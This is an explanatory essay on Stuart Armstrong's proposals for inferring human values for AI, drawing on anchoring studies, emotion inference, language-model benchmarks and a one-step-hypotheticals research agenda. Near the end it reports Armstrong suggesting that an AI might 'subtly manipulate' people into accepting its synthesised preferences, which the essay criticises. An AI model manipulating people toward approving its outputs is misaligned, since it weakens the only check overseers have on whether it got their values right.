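Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people's first answer is largely arbitrary and they then fit later answers to it. A student who agrees to pay $25 for an average wine has to value a rare one at more than that to stay consistent. Someone who remembered every earlier choice and followed logic would never contradict themselves, even if the first choice was an accident. Consistent choices therefore don't show that a person has settled preferences, which supports Armstrong's claim that rationality involves more than logic.

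Later experiments found smaller effects, and sometimes none. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, compared the original with two close replications. One, with 116 Swedish students, found the effect for five of six products, and the other, with 78 American students, found it for none. In three new experiments that Yoon and colleagues ran, students offered 19 to 26 cents more for each extra dollar in the anchoring number. Across all the studies, the average correlation between the number and the offer was 0.27, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original. The differences in procedure they tested, such as whether students used their social security number or drew a card, did not explain why the results varied so much.

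*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds a large effect across judgements of all kinds. But it also finds evidence that the effect shrinks or disappears when the number is random or when people have real incentives. Armstrong's classroom version uses a random number and could easily include real incentives too. His argument requires only that people would call such a shift a bias if it happened, whatever its size.

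The cause of the shift matters more. Yoon and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 34 per cent of participants thought their social security number was informative. Their error is a false belief about what the product is worth, and telling them that the number means nothing might correct it. An assistant that treated every anchored price as a preference, or every one as a lapse in reasoning, would miss this false belief.

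### Losses that may be purchases

Losing money doesn't prove that a choice is a mistake either. Economists often use a money pump to argue that a pattern of choice is irrational. If someone prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, a trader can charge them $1 for each swap, from A to B to C and back to A, and leave them $3 poorer.

A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that this person might enjoy the swaps, in which case the $3 bought entertainment. Someone who greatly enjoyed anchoring on numbers might likewise pay extra for the experience. Conversely, an observer who didn't know that people like coffee might think a café was pumping its regular customers for money.

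The commenter argued that anchoring counts as a bias because it isn't the sort of thing people care about, and that an observer needs psychology to find out what people do care about. Armstrong replied that this helped him clarify the issues. It also explains why he needs narratives as well as logic, since the narratives are his attempt to describe what people care about.

### Whose narratives?

Armstrong admits that all this is vague and that someone else could tell different stories about the same cases. He writes that people's narratives are as inconsistent and underdefined as their values, and that different individuals and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently.

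Research on how people explain behaviour gives this some support. Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions* summarises a 1984 study by Miller, in which people in the United States attributed a larger share of other people's behaviour to personality or attitude, and a smaller share to the situation, than Hindus in India did. An observer who explained behaviour as the Americans did would presumably be more likely to interpret the same conduct as a sign of lasting wants. The difference was greater among adults than among children, which suggests that people learn part of this habit from those around them. That fits poorly with Armstrong's view that people instinctively interpret each other in much the same way. The evidence is indirect, however, because explaining an action by someone's character is not the same as deciding whether the action was a mistake.

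In *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, Lillard examines ethnographic and experimental reports of such variation and asks whether some parts of the European-American theory of mind, the everyday understanding of other people's thoughts and motives, are universal. A reader of Armstrong's *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, a summary of his later work, suggested that an observer could use the universal parts by working out what a person wants under several theories of mind and keeping whatever they all agree on. This method would probably preserve the judgment that random numbers are irrelevant. But it might not settle the case of the insulted buyer, and an assistant would most need guidance in hard cases like that.

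Armstrong thinks that naming the emotions and narratives involved is progress, but that someone still has to choose how to resolve the inconsistencies.

### Teaching emotions first

Armstrong proposes using these ideas to change the order in which an AI learns. Under procedure P, the AI receives many answers and meta-answers and forms its own categories. Under his alternative, people first decide which emotions and narratives they care about and train the AI to recognise them. It needn't do this perfectly, since people don't either, though they do better than chance. The AI then uses those categories to interpret the answers and asks its own questions, often phrased in the same terms. People give feedback on its conclusions but don't have to label which answers are reliable. For instance, an AI that recognised family duty might discount polite thanks for a present.

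An obvious objection is that labels for emotions are human answers too. Armstrong agrees, but replies that every machine learning system depends on human answers, because people supply the data and labels, adjust the settings and judge the results, and some methods still work better than others. He argues that human feedback separates some categories more usefully than others. For example, people may find it easier to tell shame from anger than to tell a reliable statement about values from an unreliable one.

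He also expects the chosen categories to regularise the AI in a way people would be more comfortable with, because the categories hint at what people consider important. He expects them to make the AI less likely to collapse into pathological behaviour too. He thinks the method could also reveal subconscious preferences that people would endorse if they knew about them. He only suspects all this, and ran no experiment comparing his order of training with P.

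### Inferring desires from emotions

The proposal depends on whether emotions reveal what people want. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, a review, describes how people infer someone's state of mind from their emotion, which researchers call reverse appraisal. The formula is P(b, d | e, o) ∝ P(e | b, d, o) P(b, d), where b stands for beliefs, d for desires, e for the emotion and o for the outcome. A combination of beliefs and desires is more probable if it was already probable and if it would be likely to produce that emotion given the outcome.

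The term P(e | b, d, o) links desires to emotions, as the planner links preferences to behaviour. Someone who feels joy whenever their desires are frustrated would show the same emotions as an ordinary person with the opposite desires. The formula works because the observer assumes that people are pleased to get what they want, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense. An observer who sees only a face must also assume something about how people display what they feel.

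The observer also needs to know what the emotion is about. Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023), in *What Do You Care About*, give the example of someone who is joyful after buying ice cream. An observer who knows that buying ice cream leads to having it can infer that the person wanted ice cream, but software that only detects joy cannot.

People make these inferences well, at least in the laboratory. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (2018), Wu, Baker and colleagues varied whether characters wanted, expected and caused an outcome, then asked participants to infer the characters' beliefs and desires from their emotional reactions. Participants recovered the desires throughout, but beliefs were harder to infer. When a character only watched the outcome, participants' success in inferring her beliefs depended on whether they saw only her reaction to that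 outcome or also her reaction to the one she had expected.

This is encouraging for Armstrong, who needs to infer desires more than beliefs. But the experimenters had decided what each character wanted, so the participants mainly showed that they shared the experimenters' assumptions about emotions. Real people can also hide or fake their reactions.

### What language models can recognise

Language models can already do much of what Armstrong wanted from the first stage of training. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, found close agreement between models and people. In *PAIR* (2026), a conversational agent estimated how participants felt from what they told it. Its estimates correlated with the participants' own ratings at 0.68 for how pleasant the feeling was and 0.54 for how much in control they felt.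 Its estimates of arousal tracked the ratings less closely.

Models do much worse when someone's expression differs from their feelings. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) tests this with video clips and subtitles. GPT-5 described the person's real feeling correctly in 50 per cent of cases and Qwen3-VL in 40 per cent, and both often described the displayed emotion instead. When the researchers supplied a separate analysis of each character's situation, the scores rose to 60 and 51 per cent. Newer models may do better, but this is a serious weakness for Armstrong's purpose, because he most needs emotions to correct people's answers when they say one thing and feel another.

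Models may also apply emotional categories too rigidly. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) tests them on stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray them. The models linked anger with unfairness whatever the context. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports a mismatch between models and human cultural norms for emotion. A system that learned its emotional categories from such a model could start with wrong assumptions about the emotions of people from some cultures.

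Other studies test preferences directly. In an easy test from *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), people and a small Google model read part of a conversation and then answered questions about a preference the user had only implied. Both were highly accurate. *APM* (2026) warns that a model can look good on such benchmarks without learning anything about the user, by giving long, polite answers or relying on stereotypes. It therefore links users' characteristics to their preferences at random, so that only the conversation can reveal what a particular user likes.

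Records of behaviour are harder for models to use. In *GISTBench*, Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to infer people's interests from their activity in a recommendation system. The models had trouble counting signs of interest and attributing them correctly across different kinds of activity. The researchers checked their data against user surveys, so the final standard was again what people said about themselves.

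### Does theory of mind need building in?

In 2019 Armstrong expected this ability to be much harder to produce. The *Ultra-simplified research agenda* argues that an AI needs a human theory of mind to infer what people want from what they do. Humans have one by instinct but can't easily describe it explicitly. Armstrong therefore expected the problem to follow Moravec's paradox, the observation that what comes easily to people is often hard for machines. He concluded that programmers would have to build theory of mind in deliberately.

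A reader called this the weakest part of the agenda, because the same reasoning would apply to recognising pictures of cats, where general learning methods beat hand-built ones. Armstrong replied that such methods might work for theory of mind too, if programmers trained them on the right data, but that this would not settle what underdefined values should be.

Later results mostly favour general training over deliberate design. In *PAIR*, looking words up in an emotional dictionary gave an average error of 1.68 when estimating pleasantness. An unaided language model cut this to 1.33, and a deliberately designed analysis of the person's situation cut it to 1.20, so general training accounted for most of the improvement. Deliberate design still helps, as it did with the video clips, and some researchers continue to combine the two approaches. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language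 Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), for example, joins a language model to an explicit method for reasoning from actions back to goals.

Armstrong's reservation about underdefined values still holds, because a model that learns theory of mind from human writing learns from people who disagree about which influences count as biases. If nobody chooses among their views, the mix of training text will largely determine how the model judges the insulted buyer.

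## What to do when the signals disagree

Regret, answers and emotions each sometimes mislead, so an observer might combine them with behaviour and trust whatever they agree on. In December 2018 Armstrong argued that this works only while life stays roughly as it is now. If life changes more than that, he wrote, an observer needs a theory of what human values are.

Armstrong starts with the methods people had proposed for finding out what someone values. Some rely on behaviour and assume that people are fairly rational. Under that assumption, Garry Kasparov was presumably trying to win when he played the chess computer Deep Blue. Others rely on stated values, or on emotions such as regret and joy. Still others follow an explicit procedure, such as working out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

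These methods measure different things, but in everyday life they mostly give the same answer. Someone who regrets an outcome usually complains about it and tries to avoid it next time. Armstrong compares this to a town with only two kinds of weather, bright sun and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature all change together, so any one of them is enough to identify the weather. Once the town gets rain or overcast days, these measurements no longer all match.

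A powerful AI could make people's circumstances very unfamiliar, and people would want some changes that large, such as an end to absolute poverty. Behaviour, statements and regret might then each indicate a different preference. Armstrong thinks it would be a mistake to ask which one to follow, because they would no longer be correlated with one another, let alone with anything deeper. Choosing the one that best fits human values in the new situation would already require a definition of those values.

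The methods also fail in familiar situations. Some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose the 1919 World Series, witnesses in court distort the truth, and people pay to be frightened at the cinema. Most of us know when to discount such evidence, but we can't state the rule, and we don't always agree. A programmer could add an exception for each known failure, but this would not help the AI with failures nobody foresaw.

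One commenter objected that several methods with different faults should do better together than any one alone, and said he would bet on the average of fifty untrained forecasters over a single expert. Armstrong agreed, but asked what would count as a fault. The comparison with forecasting seems to favour Armstrong, because forecasters eventually learn what happened and can check whether averaging cancels their errors, but nobody can check a person's values this way.

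Wei Dai, a regular commenter on Armstrong's posts, asked about a procedure in which simulated people work out human values under ideal conditions. He saw no reason to think any other method would track those values better. Armstrong replied that he could already describe ways it could go wrong, such as social pressure among the simulated people, so it could not serve as a definition of human values. When someone answered that the simulated people could notice these dangers too, Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, because it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves.

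### What people read and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied an everyday disagreement of this kind. Twitter's ranking algorithm used engagement as evidence that a user wanted to see a tweet. It chose tweets by predicting whether the user would reply, retweet, linger for two minutes and so on.

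In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and covered the page so the user couldn't see them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then read both sets, mixed in random order, and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

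The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17). By their own ratings, users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked. Yet earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. Emotions don't settle the disagreement, because readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety with the algorithm's tweets but also more happiness.

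The data on time spent on the platform came from separate experiments, so nobody has shown that the same people who spent longer also disliked what they saw. Even if someone did show this, more data of the same kind would not show which signal to trust. The ratings may reflect considered judgement, or just the answers that sound best to a researcher. The engagement may reflect a bad habit, or an interest that people are reluctant to admit. Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each user rated most highly. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with what the user already thought, which some users might not endorse either.

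### Values as a self-model

Armstrong's own theory began with a puzzle about lying. In *Using lying to detect human values* (March 2018), he notes that we can often tell when people claim values they don't have, because they hesitate or grimace. This is odd if no observation can establish a person's values, since then nobody could detect the lie.

Armstrong's explanation is that people carry a model of their own values, and that we use this self-model to define those values. Evolution then reused the self-model for interpreting other people. Self-models are similar enough that people mostly interpret one another in similar ways. They also make values feel like facts, so lying about values produces the same signs as lying about facts. This is a conjecture, and Armstrong cites no experiment for it.

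Armstrong suggests training an AI to detect lies and misdirection about factual matters, then giving it a large collection of statements about values. This has an advantage over procedure P, because programmers can check factual claims against the world, while P checks answers only against other answers. The normative assumption is that lying about facts resembles lying about values. An experimenter could test part of this assumption by paying people to misstate which of two prizes they want, but would still have to rely on their word or their earlier choices to determine which one they really wanted.

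A commenter objected that he had seen people claim values they obviously lacked, and most of them weren't lying. They believed they were kind or loved animals and overlooked their own conduct, so even a perfect lie detector would pass their statements as true. Armstrong's definition of values is also ambiguous in such cases. If people's self-models define their values, then someone who neglects a dog but sincerely claims to love animals does value animals. If other people's models of that person count too, the models conflict, and something else has to decide between them. Another commenter thought the statement "I value animals" was nearly worthless, and that "I value animals more than economic growth" would be more informative. Comparisons like this leave less room for flattering self-description, but they still leave some.

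*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* extends the idea to the other signals. People seldom have a whole model of someone in mind, only brief fragments such as "he's being silly" or "she's angry". On this account, regret, honest statements and emotions all reveal these fragments. Regret is especially useful because it shows that what happened differed from what the model led someone to expect. If two signals disagree, the observer can ask which better reflects the model. For example, a relaxed person confiding in a computer is probably more truthful than an insecure employee on stage in front of the whole office. But Armstrong concedes that we would probably use introspection and our own models to judge this.

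### Alice's poker hand

*Poker example*, which Armstrong credits to Xavier O'Rourke, shows what an observer might gain by looking inside someone's head. Alice holds four tens in the last round of a game against Bob. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has played with great confidence. She can call, matching his bet so that both show their cards, or fold and give up the hand. She may want the money, or she may want Bob to win, hoping that this will cheer him up and he will come home with her.

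| | Alice expects to win | Alice expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants the money | Calls | Folds |
| Alice wants Bob to win | Folds | Calls |

If Alice calls, the observer learns something about the combination of her belief and her goal, but nothing about either alone. Asking her may not help, because people have strong reasons to mislead others about both poker and attraction. Her earlier hands may not help either, because she may have played hard to win money or to give Bob the pleasure of beating a worthy opponent. Armstrong accepts that giving her more options, such as raising the bet, might reveal more, but a realistic observer would also have to consider more beliefs and motives.

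In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong writes out an algorithm for her:

P_win = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂

h₁ rates Alice's cards against a random hand, h₂ estimates her chances from Bob's behaviour, and a is the weight on h₁ in P_win, her estimated chance of winning. Alice calls if P_win is above 0.5 and folds otherwise. In this hand h₁ is high and h₂ is low. With a = 1, she considers only her cards, expects to win, and calls. If she instead calls when P_win is below 0.5, and a = 0, she considers only Bob's confidence, expects to lose, and still calls. The first Alice appears to want the money, while the second appears to want Bob to win.

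This conclusion depends on what the variables mean, and Armstrong warns against trusting the helpful names he gives them. The meaning of h₁ is fairly clear, since it rises as Alice's cards improve. But h₂ is only a number that falls when Bob looks confident. (Armstrong says at one point that it rises, but then the algorithm would not behave as he describes.) If Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer, a low h₂ could mean that she expects him to have a bad hand. If she then folded based on h₂ alone, she would be giving up a hand she expected to win, so she would be trying to lose.

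Armstrong lists evidence that would support the ordinary reading. For example, h₂ might adjust in the right direction whenever Bob revealed his cards, or it might also take Alice's cards into account and rise when they were better. He argues that if an algorithm is detailed enough and well connected to the world, only a few interpretations of it make sense. Even a bad model can count as a model, as in a second example from the word game *Codenames*, where Alice's picture of Bob's word associations gets worse with every clue he gives. Armstrong would still be inclined to call this a failed attempt to understand Bob if it were part of a larger routine that Alice used whenever she saw or thought about him.

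These standards are reasonable, but they assume a variable that reliably tracks something also represents it. They also don't test the assumption that Alice is rational. An anti-rational Alice, who wants Bob to win but always picks the wrong move for that goal, could run the first algorithm even if every variable means exactly what it appears to mean.

### Partial preferences and one-step hypotheticals

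Armstrong turned this approach into a research agenda in June 2019. The Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions. The basic unit is the partial preference, which compares two situations that differ in one respect within a person's mental model. One of his examples is "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)."

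*One-step hypothetical preferences* gives a formal version. A mental model contains variables, such as whether two friends are sleeping together and whether a third friend knows. A set of states, S, fixes some of these variables and leaves the rest open. The person's judgement, J, compares two such sets, with J(S, S′) = −J(S′, S). The sign of J shows which set the person prefers, and its size shows how strongly. Someone who values honesty might judge it worse for the third friend to be deceived than to know, all else being equal. J covers only some pairs, because people compare only some situations. Another function links each set of states to the possible worlds it describes.

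People have few preferences in mind at any moment, so the observer needs a way to bring out the rest. A one-step hypothetical does this with a short question, or anything else that makes the person think briefly about a situation. It has to be the first such prompt in a given period, perhaps a week, so that earlier ones cannot influence the reaction. The subject can be new to the person. For example, Armstrong suggests asking whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a tribe of them turned up today. But the question should not lead the person through a long argument.

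Armstrong also separates simple reactions from reasoned judgments. He asks whether ten firefighters should try to save a relic from the burning cathedral of Notre-Dame if there is a 10 per cent chance that they will all die. Before answering, he weighs the relic's history, the feelings of believers, and the years of life the firefighters might lose. He treats each consideration as a partial preference, but not the final answer, because he reached it through a chain of reasoning.

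The agenda next combines the partial preferences. It groups similar ones and generalises each group, so that a fear of being mugged in an alley might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. It then puts the groups on a common scale and adds them:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

Each U on the right is a generalised preference, and its weight w depends on how strongly the person holds it. The total is a utility function, which serves as the reward function R. Meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, adjust the weights, so a wish to be more generous would increase the weight of generous impulses. The agenda also corrects for false beliefs. If someone wants to date a person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the AI counts the wish for happiness and respect and steers them away from the date.

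### Does this escape the theorem?

Armstrong argues that this definition gets around the theorem because the theorem concerns only behaviour, and mental models are part of the brain's internal process. He is right in the narrow sense that two versions of Alice with the same policy can have different mental models, so an observer who could see the models would have evidence that the theorem leaves out. But somebody still has to decide that these features of the brain count as preferences. Armstrong calls this a normative assumption and writes that "the universe does not compel us to do so".

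The advantage is also smaller in practice. Nobody can yet read partial preferences directly from a brain, so an AI would have to infer them from answers, regret and other outward signs. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* acknowledges that an AI cannot use those signs to distinguish two algorithms with identical outputs. An AI that relies on them is observing behaviour again, so the theorem applies in full.

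The definition does give programmers a reason for each exception they make. Under it, a lie is a mismatch between what someone says and their mental model. If programmers gave an AI this reason for discounting courtroom testimony, it could look for the same mismatch elsewhere, which it couldn't do with only a list of exceptions.

### Questions that create their own answers

A commenter, Avturchin, asked whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people into choices they later defend for the sake of consistency. Someone might answer the Neanderthal question at random, then find reasons for the answer. Armstrong replied that it was "a bit of both". He expected answers to vary with phrasing and timing, but not randomly, and thought the pattern of variation would be informative. Later rationalisation did not worry him, because he did not intend to ask a real person all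 these questions. The AI would estimate how the person would have reacted to each question if it had been asked first.

Ariely and colleagues' anchoring experiment gives the concern some support, since an arbitrary price in one question shifted students' answers to the next. Asking each question first would prevent earlier questions from influencing the answer in this way, but a number within the question itself could still do so. The experiment concerned prices, so it is weak evidence about moral questions.

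Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone many times, in separate hypothetical cases, what they would pay for a small violin. The answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and change when the questioner accurately describes the violin as handmade. An AI could take the average, or it could consider whether the person's evening self is more representative and whether their liking for handmade things is genuine. The person's meta-preferences would help it decide. In reality, Armstrong thinks, the AI could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed. It would have to learn from many other valuations how this person reacts to times of day and to words like "handmade".

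A commenter called tailcalled questioned whether the later answers are the tainted ones, since people usually think their opinions improve with reflection. This seems to me the harder objection. By preferring first reactions, Armstrong reduces the AI's power to manipulate people, but he also gives up some of the benefit of reflection.

First reactions can also rest on mistakes about oneself. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, Armstrong considers someone who wants apples today, will want oranges tomorrow, and wrongly expects to want apples again. He calls this a known problem with one-step hypotheticals and a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time. The problem is worse for situations further from the person's present life. *Models of preferences in distant situations* considers how someone would feel if they became poor. Their view would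 change if it happened, but they don't hold that later view now and may never hold it. That later view might also depend on whether they lost their money through illness, alcoholism or a bad investment. The agenda gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, which makes the AI more cautious there but doesn't determine which view it should use.

### Generalising, and checking the result

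The agenda relies on generalisation to cover such cases, and Wei Dai doubted that anyone could do it. He values the existence of positive conscious experiences, but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. He thought this was a very hard philosophical problem and did not see how standard machine learning could solve it. Armstrong replied that the problem belongs to an earlier stage of the agenda, which links a person's concepts to the world through the other concepts that usually accompany them. Moving the problem there does not make it easier, and Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning was "not up to the task yet, at all".

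Wei Dai also worried about the influence of meta-preferences, since many people seem to have terrible ones. Armstrong said he would give more weight to the person's ordinary preferences in those cases. But then someone has to judge which meta-preferences are terrible, and that judgement comes from outside the person whose values the AI is supposed to be finding.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic reply, argues that the agenda has too many hand-designed parts, and that much of the difficulty may be hidden in the first step, extracting both a preference and the mental model behind it. It also argues that people are unreliable judges of how to combine their preferences, so following their views on that could make the result worse.

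Another commenter pointed out that once programmers have chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no "actual preferences" left for the AI to check its result against. The commenter found this counterintuitive but liberating, because the task becomes modelling people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong agreed and said this was one reason he wrote of "synthesising" preferences rather than learning them.

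Armstrong still thinks the result can be good or bad. Some concerns, such as the fear that the whole procedure might produce a disaster, don't fit naturally into partial preferences, and people can use them to judge the outcome. But a person may reject the outcome only because a machine produced it. Armstrong suggests involving people in the construction. He even suggests that, if the result seemed safe enough, we might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" them towards accepting it. A reader replied that anyone who discovered this would trust the AI less. Manipulation would also weaken the only check available, because approval that the AI has produced is not evidence that it got the person's values right.

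### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong later worked on a broader form of the same problem. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, describes concept extrapolation as sensibly extending an AI's concepts to unfamiliar situations. One example is deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. If every hot dog in the training pictures has a sausage in a split bun, then "has a sausage" and "has a split bun" fit the labels equally well. The AI can't distinguish between them until it sees a sausage in a pitta, just as the instruments in Armstrong's town agree until it rains.

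AXRP also gives the example of what "mass" means once someone learns about special relativity. An object's mass at rest and its resistance to being pushed are nearly equal at everyday speeds but differ substantially near the speed of light. Physicists can use the word for either quantity and still make the same predictions, because their equations keep track of both. An assistant choosing between what people read and what they say they want to read can't treat the two as interchangeable, because its choice determines what they see next.
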